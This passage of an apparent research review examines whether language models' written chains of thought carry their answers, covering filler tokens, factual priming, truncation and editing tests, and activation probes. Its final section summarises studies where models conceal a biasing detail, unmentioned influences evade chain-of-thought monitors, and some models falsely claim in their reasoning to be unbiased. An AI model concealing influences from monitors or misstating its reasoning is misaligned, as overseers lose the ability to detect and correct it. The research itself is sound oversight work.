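According to the paper's introduction, shuffling lines lowers scores by less than half a point for all models and subjects. That is true of AIME, but on CodeElo the three models lost between 2 and 10 points. Shuffling words lowered CodeElo scores far more than shuffling lines did. A reader can pick an AIME answer out of jumbled text because it is a single whole number, but a program is long and its parts have to be in order.

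Masking parts of the AIME text shows more about what the reader uses. GPT-OSS got nothing right when every digit was masked, since this hides the answer and all the results leading up to it. It scored 96% when every letter was masked, slightly better than with the intact text, and still scored 73% when only the correct answer was masked. In the problem about bases, it would then see "21+49 =" with no total and have to do the addition itself. The reader often copies the answer, but it can also take a short step from the results it finds.

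The model doesn't simply pick the most frequent candidate answer either. Chen and colleagues inserted three copies of a sentence giving 123 as the answer for every appearance of the true answer, and accuracy on otherwise intact text did not change. A version of OLMo without instruction training handled shuffled AIME text as well as the finished model did, so the tolerance for shuffling does not come from training in how to reason.

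When one model reads another's reasoning, the result also depends on what the reader has to do. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) reports that a reader that must answer at once succeeds on AIME largely because the text contains the answer, but that even a partial text helps if the reader can continue the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) likewise points out that a model could use its steps to compute an answer while writing them, and still rely on the stated answer when it reads them back.

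The order of reasoning steps does matter when a model is learning to write them. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) trained models on worked solutions damaged in different ways. Deleting, inserting or shuffling steps reduced the models' accuracy far more than altering details within the steps. A more direct test of how order affects writing would be to shuffle the first half of a solution and have a model write the second half. The first half would not contain the answer, so the model could not copy it and would have to use the shuffled steps.

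### Reasoning about trivia

A chain of thought has an obvious use in a maths problem, but it is less clear why it should help a model name the author of a book. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. It used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as "Who is [X] married to?".

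They sampled 100 answers to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ answers would be right. If $c$ of the 100 are right, that chance is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{100-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{100}{k}$$

If two of 100 sampled answers to a question are correct, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@10 is about 19%. Reasoning raised pass@$k$ for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gap between results with and without reasoning often widened as $k$ increased. With reasoning, the models produced correct answers that they almost never gave without it.

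Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that models trained to reason became more consistently correct when they used reasoning. Wider guessing would also raise the chance of getting at least one correct answer in many attempts, but it would make the models less consistently correct. Breaking questions into steps doesn't explain the improvement well either, because about 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact. The more complex questions did not clearly benefit more, though there were few of them.

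### "Let me think."

One possible explanation is that every extra token, whatever its content, gives the model another pass through its layers before it has to answer. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

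With reasoning mode on in both cases, the model did consistently better when "Let me think." was repeated than when it appeared once, so the benefit does not come just from having reasoning mode on. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler tokens did not help models released before 2024, but that adding a string of numbers as filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition maths from 45% to 51% when it could not write out any reasoning.

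In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens inside a model as it processes filler. They put a row of dots, or a sequence of numbers or letters, between a question and its answer. One question was to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). Filler that counted upward raised Kimi K2's accuracy on such sums from 27% to 36%. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model had nothing to work on yet.

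They then converted the activations at each dot into the number the model would most likely have produced from them. In DeepSeek V3, the first atomic number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by copying its stored activations at the dots from one question to another. In sums with one remembered fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, this raised the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidate answers to the second question. The model gave that answer 13% of the time. The dots are the same for every question, so they can't prime a particular answer. The model was retrieving facts and combining them, which is inference in the thin sense,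 and none of it appeared in the text. Qwen 3 480B gained nothing from filler on the addition problems, however, so not every large model can do this.

For trivia, extra computation may account for most of the improvement in the accuracy of a single answer. Filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2%. Gekhman and colleagues report 27.9% for ordinary reasoning on a slightly different set, 975 of the 1,000 SimpleQA-Verified questions, so filler produced well over half of the improvement. However, filler fell clearly short of full reasoning on their summary measure, which gives more weight to large numbers of attempts.

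### The tenth king of Nepal

With reasoning off, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed ten kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from its reasoning, removed the one that identified Birendra as the tenth king, and gave the model the rest with reasoning off. It again answered Birendra. When meaningless text of the same length replaced the facts, it named the seventh king.

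They call this effect factual priming and compare it to spreading activation in human memory. They tested it on both sets of questions by having a model extract the facts from each chain of thought. They discarded facts that only repeated the question, and any that linked the question to the correct answer or to the answer the model had given. They then used the remaining facts either as extra context with reasoning off or in place of the chain of thought with reasoning on.

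In both cases, the facts did much better than filler of the same length and recovered most of the improvement in pass@$k$. On EntityQuestions, replacing the chain of thought with a list of facts worked as well as full reasoning and used far less text. Some lists could still mention the correct answer in another context, so the researchers also tried removing every fact that contained it. This reduced the benefit, but the remaining facts still did much better than filler.

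These comparisons show that the facts help, but not whether they help because they are related to the question. A list of true facts that the model had recalled for a different question would test this, serving the same purpose as the unrelated word "doctor" in the bread-and-butter experiment. If those facts helped as much, the benefit would come from something else, such as having factual statements in the context.

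The example of the kings is also a less pure case of priming than it seems. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) describes recalling the first nine kings as a semantic warm-up for the tenth. But a model that has the first nine in order only needs to remember who succeeded King Mahendra to work out the answer. That is an inference with one retrieved premise, like the conclusion about the roommate and the landlord in the first section. Facts about the same kings that left out their order, such as where they were born, would be a better test of priming.

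### False facts along the way

When a model supplies its own facts, some may be false. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash with web search to check the facts in 100 chains of thought per question. The table shows how often the chains led to a correct answer.

| | Only correct facts | At least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

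Part of this gap must come from the questions, because a model that knows little about a subject tends to get both the facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared chains for the same question, using only questions with at least ten chains with correct facts and ten with false ones. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its success rate with correct ones and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If the SimpleQA-Verified line passes through zero, a success rate of 50% with correct facts would fall to about 42% with a false one. This gap of 8 points compares with 15 for the dataset as a whole.

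Even a gap of 8 points may be too high. Ten chains give only a rough estimate of a success rate, and random error in the rates along the horizontal axis flattens the line. Suppose that false facts make no difference, and that true success rates average 50% across questions with a variance of 0.1. With ten correct-fact chains per question, the average sampling variance is 0.015, so the expected slope is

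$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.015} \approx 0.87$$

Questions with more chains have less error, so error may not explain the whole result, but a slope below 1 is weak evidence by itself. A more convincing test would have the model answer from a list of correct facts and from the same list with one fact made false.

Choosing only chains whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This is not very practical for answering trivia questions, since a checker with web search could presumably look up the answer directly. Gekhman and colleagues suggest using the fact checks during training instead, to reward chains with accurate facts.

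### When association is the right mechanism

To name a book's author from its title, a model has to retrieve a stored connection, because the name can't be deduced from the title. If recalling related facts helps it do that, association is what the question requires.

Calderon and colleagues found that such retrieval is often the weak point. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the preceding passage, which is a strong prime. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two in each direction. A model might correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig, for example, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

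GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%. Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of those they had not stored. Since each question needed only one fact, Calderon and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to better recall and little to inference.

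Models may not yet make full use of this kind of recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved GPT-OSS-20B's recall by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of factual questions but did not help the models on maths.

In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write down linking facts, which a separate, unchanged model then used to answer questions. For Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on three sets of questions that require several facts rose from 26.4% to 33.2%. GPT-4o judged that over 80% of the added facts could not have come from the context provided. However, training rewarded any addition that led to the right answer, even one that stated it, so some of the improvement could come from the second model reading an answer that the first had already found. Removing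 facts that reveal the answer, as Gekhman and colleagues did, would show how much of the improvement was due to priming.

Association is most likely to mislead when the model has not stored the fact, because it may still produce related names. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared Qwen3 models with and without reasoning on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions. Reasoning corrected some wrong answers but also replaced some correct ones with wrong ones. The paper suggests that when a model is uncertain, a longer chain of thought adds no evidence and may confuse similar people or places, or elaborate on unsupported connections.

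It can also mislead when the premises alone are supposed to settle the question, as in the cigarette arguments.

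## Whether the written steps carry the answer

If a model infers its answer through the steps it writes, changing a step should change the answer, and the answer should not be readable from the model's activations before it writes the steps. Researchers have tested both predictions, but neither test is conclusive on its own. The answer may stay the same because the model corrected a planted mistake, which itself takes inference. An answer that is readable early may have been inferred before the model wrote any steps, as when DeepSeek V3 added atomic numbers with a row of dots in place of written steps.

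### Cutting and editing the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the tests that much later work builds on. They used a model with 175 billion parameters. In one question, 30% of the fictional Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to find that 7.2% of all Huhulians own at least four.

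In one test, the researchers cut off the chain of thought after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. In another, a second model put a mistake into one sentence and the original model continued from there. In one example, the mistake changed 24% to 20%, and the model calculated 6%. Since 6% was not one of the options, the model chose 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer.

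The last two columns of the table show roughly what proportion of answers changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or edited the text.

| Test | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
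| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The written steps affected answers far more on algebra problems than on easy science questions. On LogiQA, they changed many answers without noticeably improving accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning in most tasks. The main objection to reading this as a decline in faithfulness comes from *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), which repeated the measurement on three families of open models. A model that can answer a question unaided doesn't need the text, so it may get a low faithfulness score simply because it is accurate. If it is given a faulty chain of thought for an easy question and still answers correctly, the test counts that as unfaithful, though most users would prefer it to following the mistake.

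### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for a model's answer in its activations at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", before it had written any reasoning. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question, including whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. They computed a difference-in-means vector between "yes" and "no" answers, then checked how well this direction predicted the model's answers to new questions.

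Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a random question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than a random one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows the range across the five models and how often a correct answer changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots or with a misleading version.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Changed by dots (%) | Changed by misleading reasoning (%) |
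|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Social norms | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

Answers were hardest to predict in logical deduction, where reasoning also helped most. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task from 65% to 90%. The low figures for dots are weaker evidence of early commitment than they look, because a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will repeat its earlier answer half the time.

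On anachronisms, the models rarely needed their written reasoning, but they usually followed misleading reasoning. They seem to have had an answer from the start and abandoned it when the text contradicted it. An editing test alone would have suggested instead that the text produced their answers.

Cox and colleagues then added the "yes" or "no" direction to the activations while the model wrote. This often flipped answers that had been correct, more often than adding random directions of the same length did. Random directions also had some effect, since a large change to the activations in any direction can damage a model's reasoning until it only guesses.

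The text that accompanied the flipped answers went wrong in two ways. Sometimes the model invented a premise. Asked whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible, it wrote that he is a basketball player and answered "yes". In other cases the premises were correct but the conclusion did not follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then labeled the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. In a random sample of 200 cases, GPT-5-mini found 47 with only a false premise, 40 with only an unsupported conclusion and 108 with both. It labeled the other five sound, presumably by mistake.

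In the Messi case, the answer seems to have determined the premise, which is the reverse of inference. Someone who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the premise would find nothing wrong. The limes case is harder to interpret because Cox and colleagues kept adding the direction while the model wrote its final answer, which may have pushed the model towards the word "no". Stopping the intervention just before the answer would show whether the effect had passed through the reasoning.

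The answers of GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model tested, were much harder to predict in advance, except on anachronisms, and steering barely changed them. The model may work out more of the answer in its written steps, or this kind of steering may not suit it.

### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They call a chain of thought performative if the model has already settled on an answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. The first was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. The second was to make the model answer immediately. The third was a monitor, a separate language model that was given only the text and could reply that there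 was no answer yet.

On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe could often predict the answer from the beginning, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured performativity as the difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor gained accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so early commitment was still noticeable on the harder questions.

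The measure can be near zero even when the text does not reveal everything. If the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout, both would improve at the same rate and the measure would be zero.

Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, gives an example of each kind in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*. On a history question, the probe predicted the answer with high confidence before the prompt had ended, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the options several times. On a Python question, the probe first favoured option B, then switched sharply to C at the step where the model wrote the relevant syntax rule.

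Phrases such as "wait" and "aha" appeared about half as often in responses where the probe was confident throughout, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty. However, individual phrases did not reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy, so most of that text was unnecessary for the answer. Goodfire adds that calling this text "performative" does not imply deception.

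Early commitment on recall questions is consistent with the model retrieving the answer by association and then writing an argument for it. But the probe cannot distinguish this retrieval from a short inference that fits within one pass through the layers.

### Relevant content

Extra text might also help for reasons unrelated to its meaning, such as its length or style. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested this with five Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. They gave each model growing portions of its own reasoning and made it answer immediately. They repeated the experiment with other text of the same length. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with no reasoning, across all five models and two sets of questions.

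| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens, shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Length and style therefore explain little of the benefit. Shuffled tokens could still prime related words, but they helped less than the shuffled words in Wang and Wei's experiments, perhaps because shuffling tokens also breaks up longer words.

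Text that is relevant to the question can still mislead a model. When a stronger model was given 80% of a weaker model's wrong reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, it was right only 16% to 25% of the time if it had to answer at once, and 26% to 50% of the time if it could continue the reasoning first. Formatting also affected answers, as Qwen3-8B often ended its reasoning with a command to put the answer in a box, which pushed it towards option A.

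Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured the contribution of each part of a chain of thought. If $c_{<t}$ is the text written before point $t$, its potential is

$$\text{pot}(c_{<t}) = P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{question},\, c_{<t})$$

They estimated this by having the model finish the text 128 times from the same point. A useful step should raise the potential. One example involves the identity

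$$n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)+1 = (n^2+3n+1)^2$$

With $n = 28$, the identity $n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 = (n^2 + 3n + 1)^2$ reduces the square root of $28 \times 29 \times 30 \times 31 + 1$ to $784 + 84 + 1 = 869$. Someone who knows the identity needs only simple arithmetic.

On competition maths, 36% to 62% of successful chains had a sharp rise of this kind. But the potential stayed near zero until just before the answer in 20% of successful chains from Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 0% for the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. This pattern usually meant that the model had guessed, which could not be seen from the number of correct answers alone.

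### Changing one step to get a predicted answer

If editing a written step changes the answer, the edit might only have confused the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) used a stricter test in which each edit should lead to one particular new answer. The problems contained facts about made-up names in the form "the *r* of X is Y", and the model had to follow a chain of two to six facts. When an edit changed the entity named in a step, the remaining facts led to a different, known answer.

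The researchers replaced the model's activations at the written step with those from a run in which the step named the other entity. In Qwen3-4B, this produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activations at a random position. Changing the original fact in the prompt in the same way produced the predicted answer 83% of the time. The paper reports that the effect of the steps is 96% of that 83% ceiling, but dividing 76.9 by 83 gives about 93%.

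This is good evidence of inference in the thin sense, because the names had no familiar associations and the model had to combine the altered step with the next fact to reach the predicted answer.

Editing the text itself worked more often, 88.2% of the time. The difference was largest on the two-step problems, at about 20 points. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing tests overstate how much the steps matter. But their method may understate how much they matter, because the model could still have used the original name, which remained in the text, through earlier layers.

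Qwen3-1.7B gave the predicted answer 68% of the time on two-step problems but 30% on six-step ones. Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% regardless of the number of steps. All the problems were simple lookups, and the models were told to write every step, so these percentages may not apply to ordinary reasoning.

### Right answers after invalid steps

A step can also affect the answer without being correct. Pages of ordinary reasoning are hard to check for validity, so some researchers train small models on problems where a program can check every line.

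In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes. The training text listed the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before each path. On mazes like those in training, 98% of the correct paths came after a valid list of steps. In a separate test of difficulty, with a smaller training set, the figure fell to 62% and then 52% on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training.

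These figures sound worse than they are, because one error anywhere makes the whole list invalid. The first group of harder mazes needed roughly 750 operations each. A model that got each operation right with a probability of 99.94% would produce a fully valid list only

$$0.9994^{750} \approx 0.64$$

or 64% of the time. Many of the invalid lists may have been almost entirely correct.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in school-style maths problems. Invalid steps preceded 0.5% of correct answers at the hardest level used in training and 31.6% at the hardest level tested. Just over half of these invalid solutions had no errors of form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. For example, a step might add the number of manatees in a marsh instead of the number of glands in a manatee. If both numbers are 21, the answer is still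 right, and a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the mistake.

Both teams also trained models on steps taken from unrelated problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The mazes are the same type as those in training, and the 20-operation maths problems are harder than those in training.

| Steps in the training text | Mazes | Maths, up to 15 operations | Maths, 20 operations |
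|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.9 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| From another problem | 83.3 | 81.7 | 16.5 |
| None | 10.0 | 87.6 | 18.0 |

In the mazes, irrelevant steps helped as much as correct ones. The models may have used the long text as other models use filler, to compute something the words don't express. In maths, irrelevant steps were slightly worse than none, and the model could solve many of the harder problems only with relevant ones. The maze result shows that text can help even when its meaning is irrelevant to the problem, but it doesn't establish that models trained on relevant steps ignore their meaning.

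Further training that rewarded only correct answers did not reliably make the steps more valid. In one group of maze models, accuracy rose on every type of maze, while the share of correct answers with valid steps fell from 81–93% to 43–52%.

### Objections to calling it reasoning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude that researchers should stop calling a model's written steps reasoning or thinking, and prefer the term "intermediate tokens". They argue that an "aha" in the text need not mean the model has realised anything. They also argue that human-sounding steps can make people trust wrong answers, citing an experiment in which people who saw a model's reasoning were more likely to accept incorrect answers than people who saw only the answer. They advise verifying the solution itself.

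In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati proposes that models perform "approximate retrieval" and compares their written steps to words someone mumbles to jog their memory. This is close to priming, and it fits the finding that lists of related facts helped Gemini answer trivia questions. It fits the results with made-up names less well, because nothing in Qwen3-4B's memory connected the names, yet changing one step usually led to the answer the altered step implied.

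*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position between these views. It distinguishes the tokens, which store computed results for later use, from the text as a person reads it. The stored results can be essential even if their English meaning is misleading. That would explain why the maze models needed some text, even though it didn't have to be correct. In the lookup problems, by contrast, the stored information largely matched the English meaning.

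The recommendation to avoid the word "reasoning" seems too broad if it covers both cases. The warning about trust is sound either way, since a reader who sees a correct answer and carefully checks the arithmetic can still miss an invalid step.

### Proofs checked by computer

The small models in these experiments wrote many invalid steps, but AI systems in 2026 also produced long proofs in which every step is valid. On October 26, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle with a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. With $n$ switches there are $2^n$ possible settings. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with $n$ for every method, but the model proved that a method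 with slower growth exists.

OpenAI checked the proof with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. People must still check that the formal theorem means what they think it means. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the theorem correctly states the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the main paper's. He also calculated that the algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which makes it useless in practice but does not affect the proof.

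In September, Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents working under OpenAI's mathematicians had shown that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids can "blow up". Lean checked that proof too.

In such a proof, the written steps carry the conclusion in a logical sense. If someone deletes a necessary step, Lean rejects the rest. This holds however the model found the steps, and even if no person can follow them. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, called the first version of its refutation "completely unreadable", according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. The invented premise about Messi, by contrast, was easy to read but false.

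A valid proof reveals less about how the model discovered it, especially if a checker helped during the search. Suppose a system has to find 1,000 steps in a row and each proposal is right 99% of the time. Without a checker, its chance of getting all of them right is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 1 in 23,000. If a checker rejects each wrong step and the system tries again, it needs only about 1,010 proposals. Even a system that was right 10% of the time would need about 10,000. Success with a checker is therefore much weaker evidence that the model itself can tell valid steps from invalid ones.

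However, Lean checks only whether a step follows, not whether it is useful, and a search through valid but pointless steps would never end. The search needs a source of promising steps, and association with earlier proofs could suggest many of them. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. It used known mathematical tools in an area where they appear to have been new, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Recalling a tool from another field may well be associative, but applying it to a new theorem requires steps that fit that theorem's exact premises. The model could not have copied the proof from its training text because no proof existed.

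These proofs are therefore strong evidence against the idea that AI systems can only repeat familiar arguments. They do not show which steps a model inferred before writing them, which it found by trial and error, or which it produced by association. Outside researchers cannot easily apply the tests in this section, because OpenAI does not publish its models' raw chains of thought. For the unit distance result, it released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

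A researcher could run one experiment without the original reasoning by removing a necessary assumption from a theorem and asking a model to prove it without access to Lean. If the model relies on the theorem's resemblance to others, it might write much the same proof as before, but if it uses the premises, it should get stuck at the step that needs the missing one.

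## What a monitor can see of associative influence

A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's chain of thought to learn about its behaviour, such as whether a hint swayed the answer. The experiments in the previous section changed the text or the activations and observed the effect on the answer, but a monitor usually has only the text as the model wrote it.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

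Faithfulness is how far a chain of thought reflects the factors and steps that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect a given property of the model's behaviour. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) give both testable definitions in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. A written step is faithful if the model's activations encode its content and that encoding helps cause the output. A behaviour is monitorable if a particular monitor detects it better than a simple baseline does on new cases, so monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the text.

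In the first case study, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. A direction in its activations correlated with identifying a flaw. Removing that direction changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is modest evidence that the stated step mattered. A jury of three OpenAI models then rated each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Although the jury had the code, the reasoning and the reference answer, it was right only 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always answering "correct". In one case, all three jurors accepted the model's false claim that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim is false because the functions that measure and copy the string stop at the same null character.

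The second case study used hints from an authority. When a prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer about Pope Urban II and Jerusalem, the model switched to it. A monitor correctly sorted 22 such cases into changed and unchanged answers. But seven attempts to find a place inside the model where the hint took effect failed, so nobody knows whether the written reasoning reflects how the hint worked.

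Neither case separates the two properties completely. The evidence for faithfulness in the first is weak, and the second doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful. The monitor in the second case could also have worked without the reasoning, since a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. The distinction still holds, because an honest argument can be too difficult for its reader to check, and reasoning that misleads can still reveal that a model is about to cheat.

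### Influence that never becomes a step

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 decide on pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one version, saying the applicant's debts were too high for their income. It approved the other, saying good credit outweighed the same debts. The model didn't give religion as a reason in either explanation.

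Both explanations discuss things a loan officer should consider. If the sentence about religion worked by association, it may only have changed how serious the debts seemed, or which consideration came up first. The model would then never have reasoned from the applicant's religion to the decision, so it would have had no such step to write down or leave out. Similarly, a stray word might add one option to a list of possible answers. A monitor sees that list but not the one the model would have written without the word. In both cases, the monitor could miss the influence even if the model had no intention of hiding it.

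Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, measured how much harder such influence is to detect. They gave seven reasoning models the same biasing detail in two versions of a prompt. One version told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had. The other included the detail without any such instruction, for example as a passing remark that an airline had attracted criticism for its labour practices. They told a monitor based on GPT-5 which detail to look for. The table shows how often it detected the influence when the model's behaviour had shifted.

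| Task | Told to act on it and conceal it (%) | No instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | 62 | 16 |
| Rating essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 68 | 57 |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60 | 5 (Grok 3 Mini: 75) |
| Choosing a software library | 94 | 93 |

On three of the four tasks, the models generally revealed more when the prompt told them to hide something. An instruction is part of the task, so a model tends to write about it while working out how to comply, but it can react to a passing remark without mentioning the remark.

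Some of these influences may not be associative. A user who brings up labour practices may well care about them, and a model that avoids the airline could be sensibly inferring the user's wishes. A patient's remark that Mercury is in retrograde, which also shifted some ratings, is more clearly irrelevant. In the multiple-choice task, the detail was that the correct answers to the worked examples all fell in the same position. Those questions were so hard that models may have changed some answers by chance, in which case there was no influence on those answers for the monitor to detect.

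Instructions meant to reduce bias made detection worse. Adding an instruction to focus on practical factors such as price and timing cut detection on the first task from 16% to 5%, but the models switched their choices almost as often. A developer who read the reasoning after adding such an instruction might wrongly conclude that it had reduced the bias.

Detection improved when the models had to infer the biasing fact from clues. For example, the prompt scattered clues linking an airline to a contractor that had withheld wages, instead of stating that the airline's parent company had done so. On the details that Duzan and Stickland could rewrite this way, detection rose from 12% to 51%. For the strongest models, the chains of clues had to be 15 links long, because these models could follow shorter ones without writing anything down.

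*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) reports that models' own values can also shift their answers, including rough numerical estimates. Claude models falsely claimed in their reasoning to be unbiased, while Qwen models explained how their values had affected the estimate. Whether an influence shows up in the text therefore depends partly on the model.

### Whether leaving something out is unfaithful

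This line of research goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023), which predates today's reasoning models. As Duzan and Stickland summarise it, features of the prompt such as the order of the answers influenced the models' choices, but the written explanations did not mention these features.

The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* replies that such experiments test only whether the answer depends on the written text alone. Human explanations would fail that test too, because most decisions depend on more factors than anyone could list. According to a note added later, the essay's account of the 2023 paper was partly wrong, but not in a way that changes the conclusion. Dots have since helped DeepSeek V3 solve equations, which weakens the essay's claim that such filler does not normally help a model.

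*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that an unmentioned hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful, since a model's computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step story. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the practical issue is whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor a model. Its experiments suggest that the text might.

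These are good reasons not to dismiss chains of thought altogether. But they are less reassuring about associative influence, which a step-by-step account probably leaves out. Even an unintentional omission can mislead a rejected applicant about why the bank turned them down.

### Hints in the reasoning but not the answer

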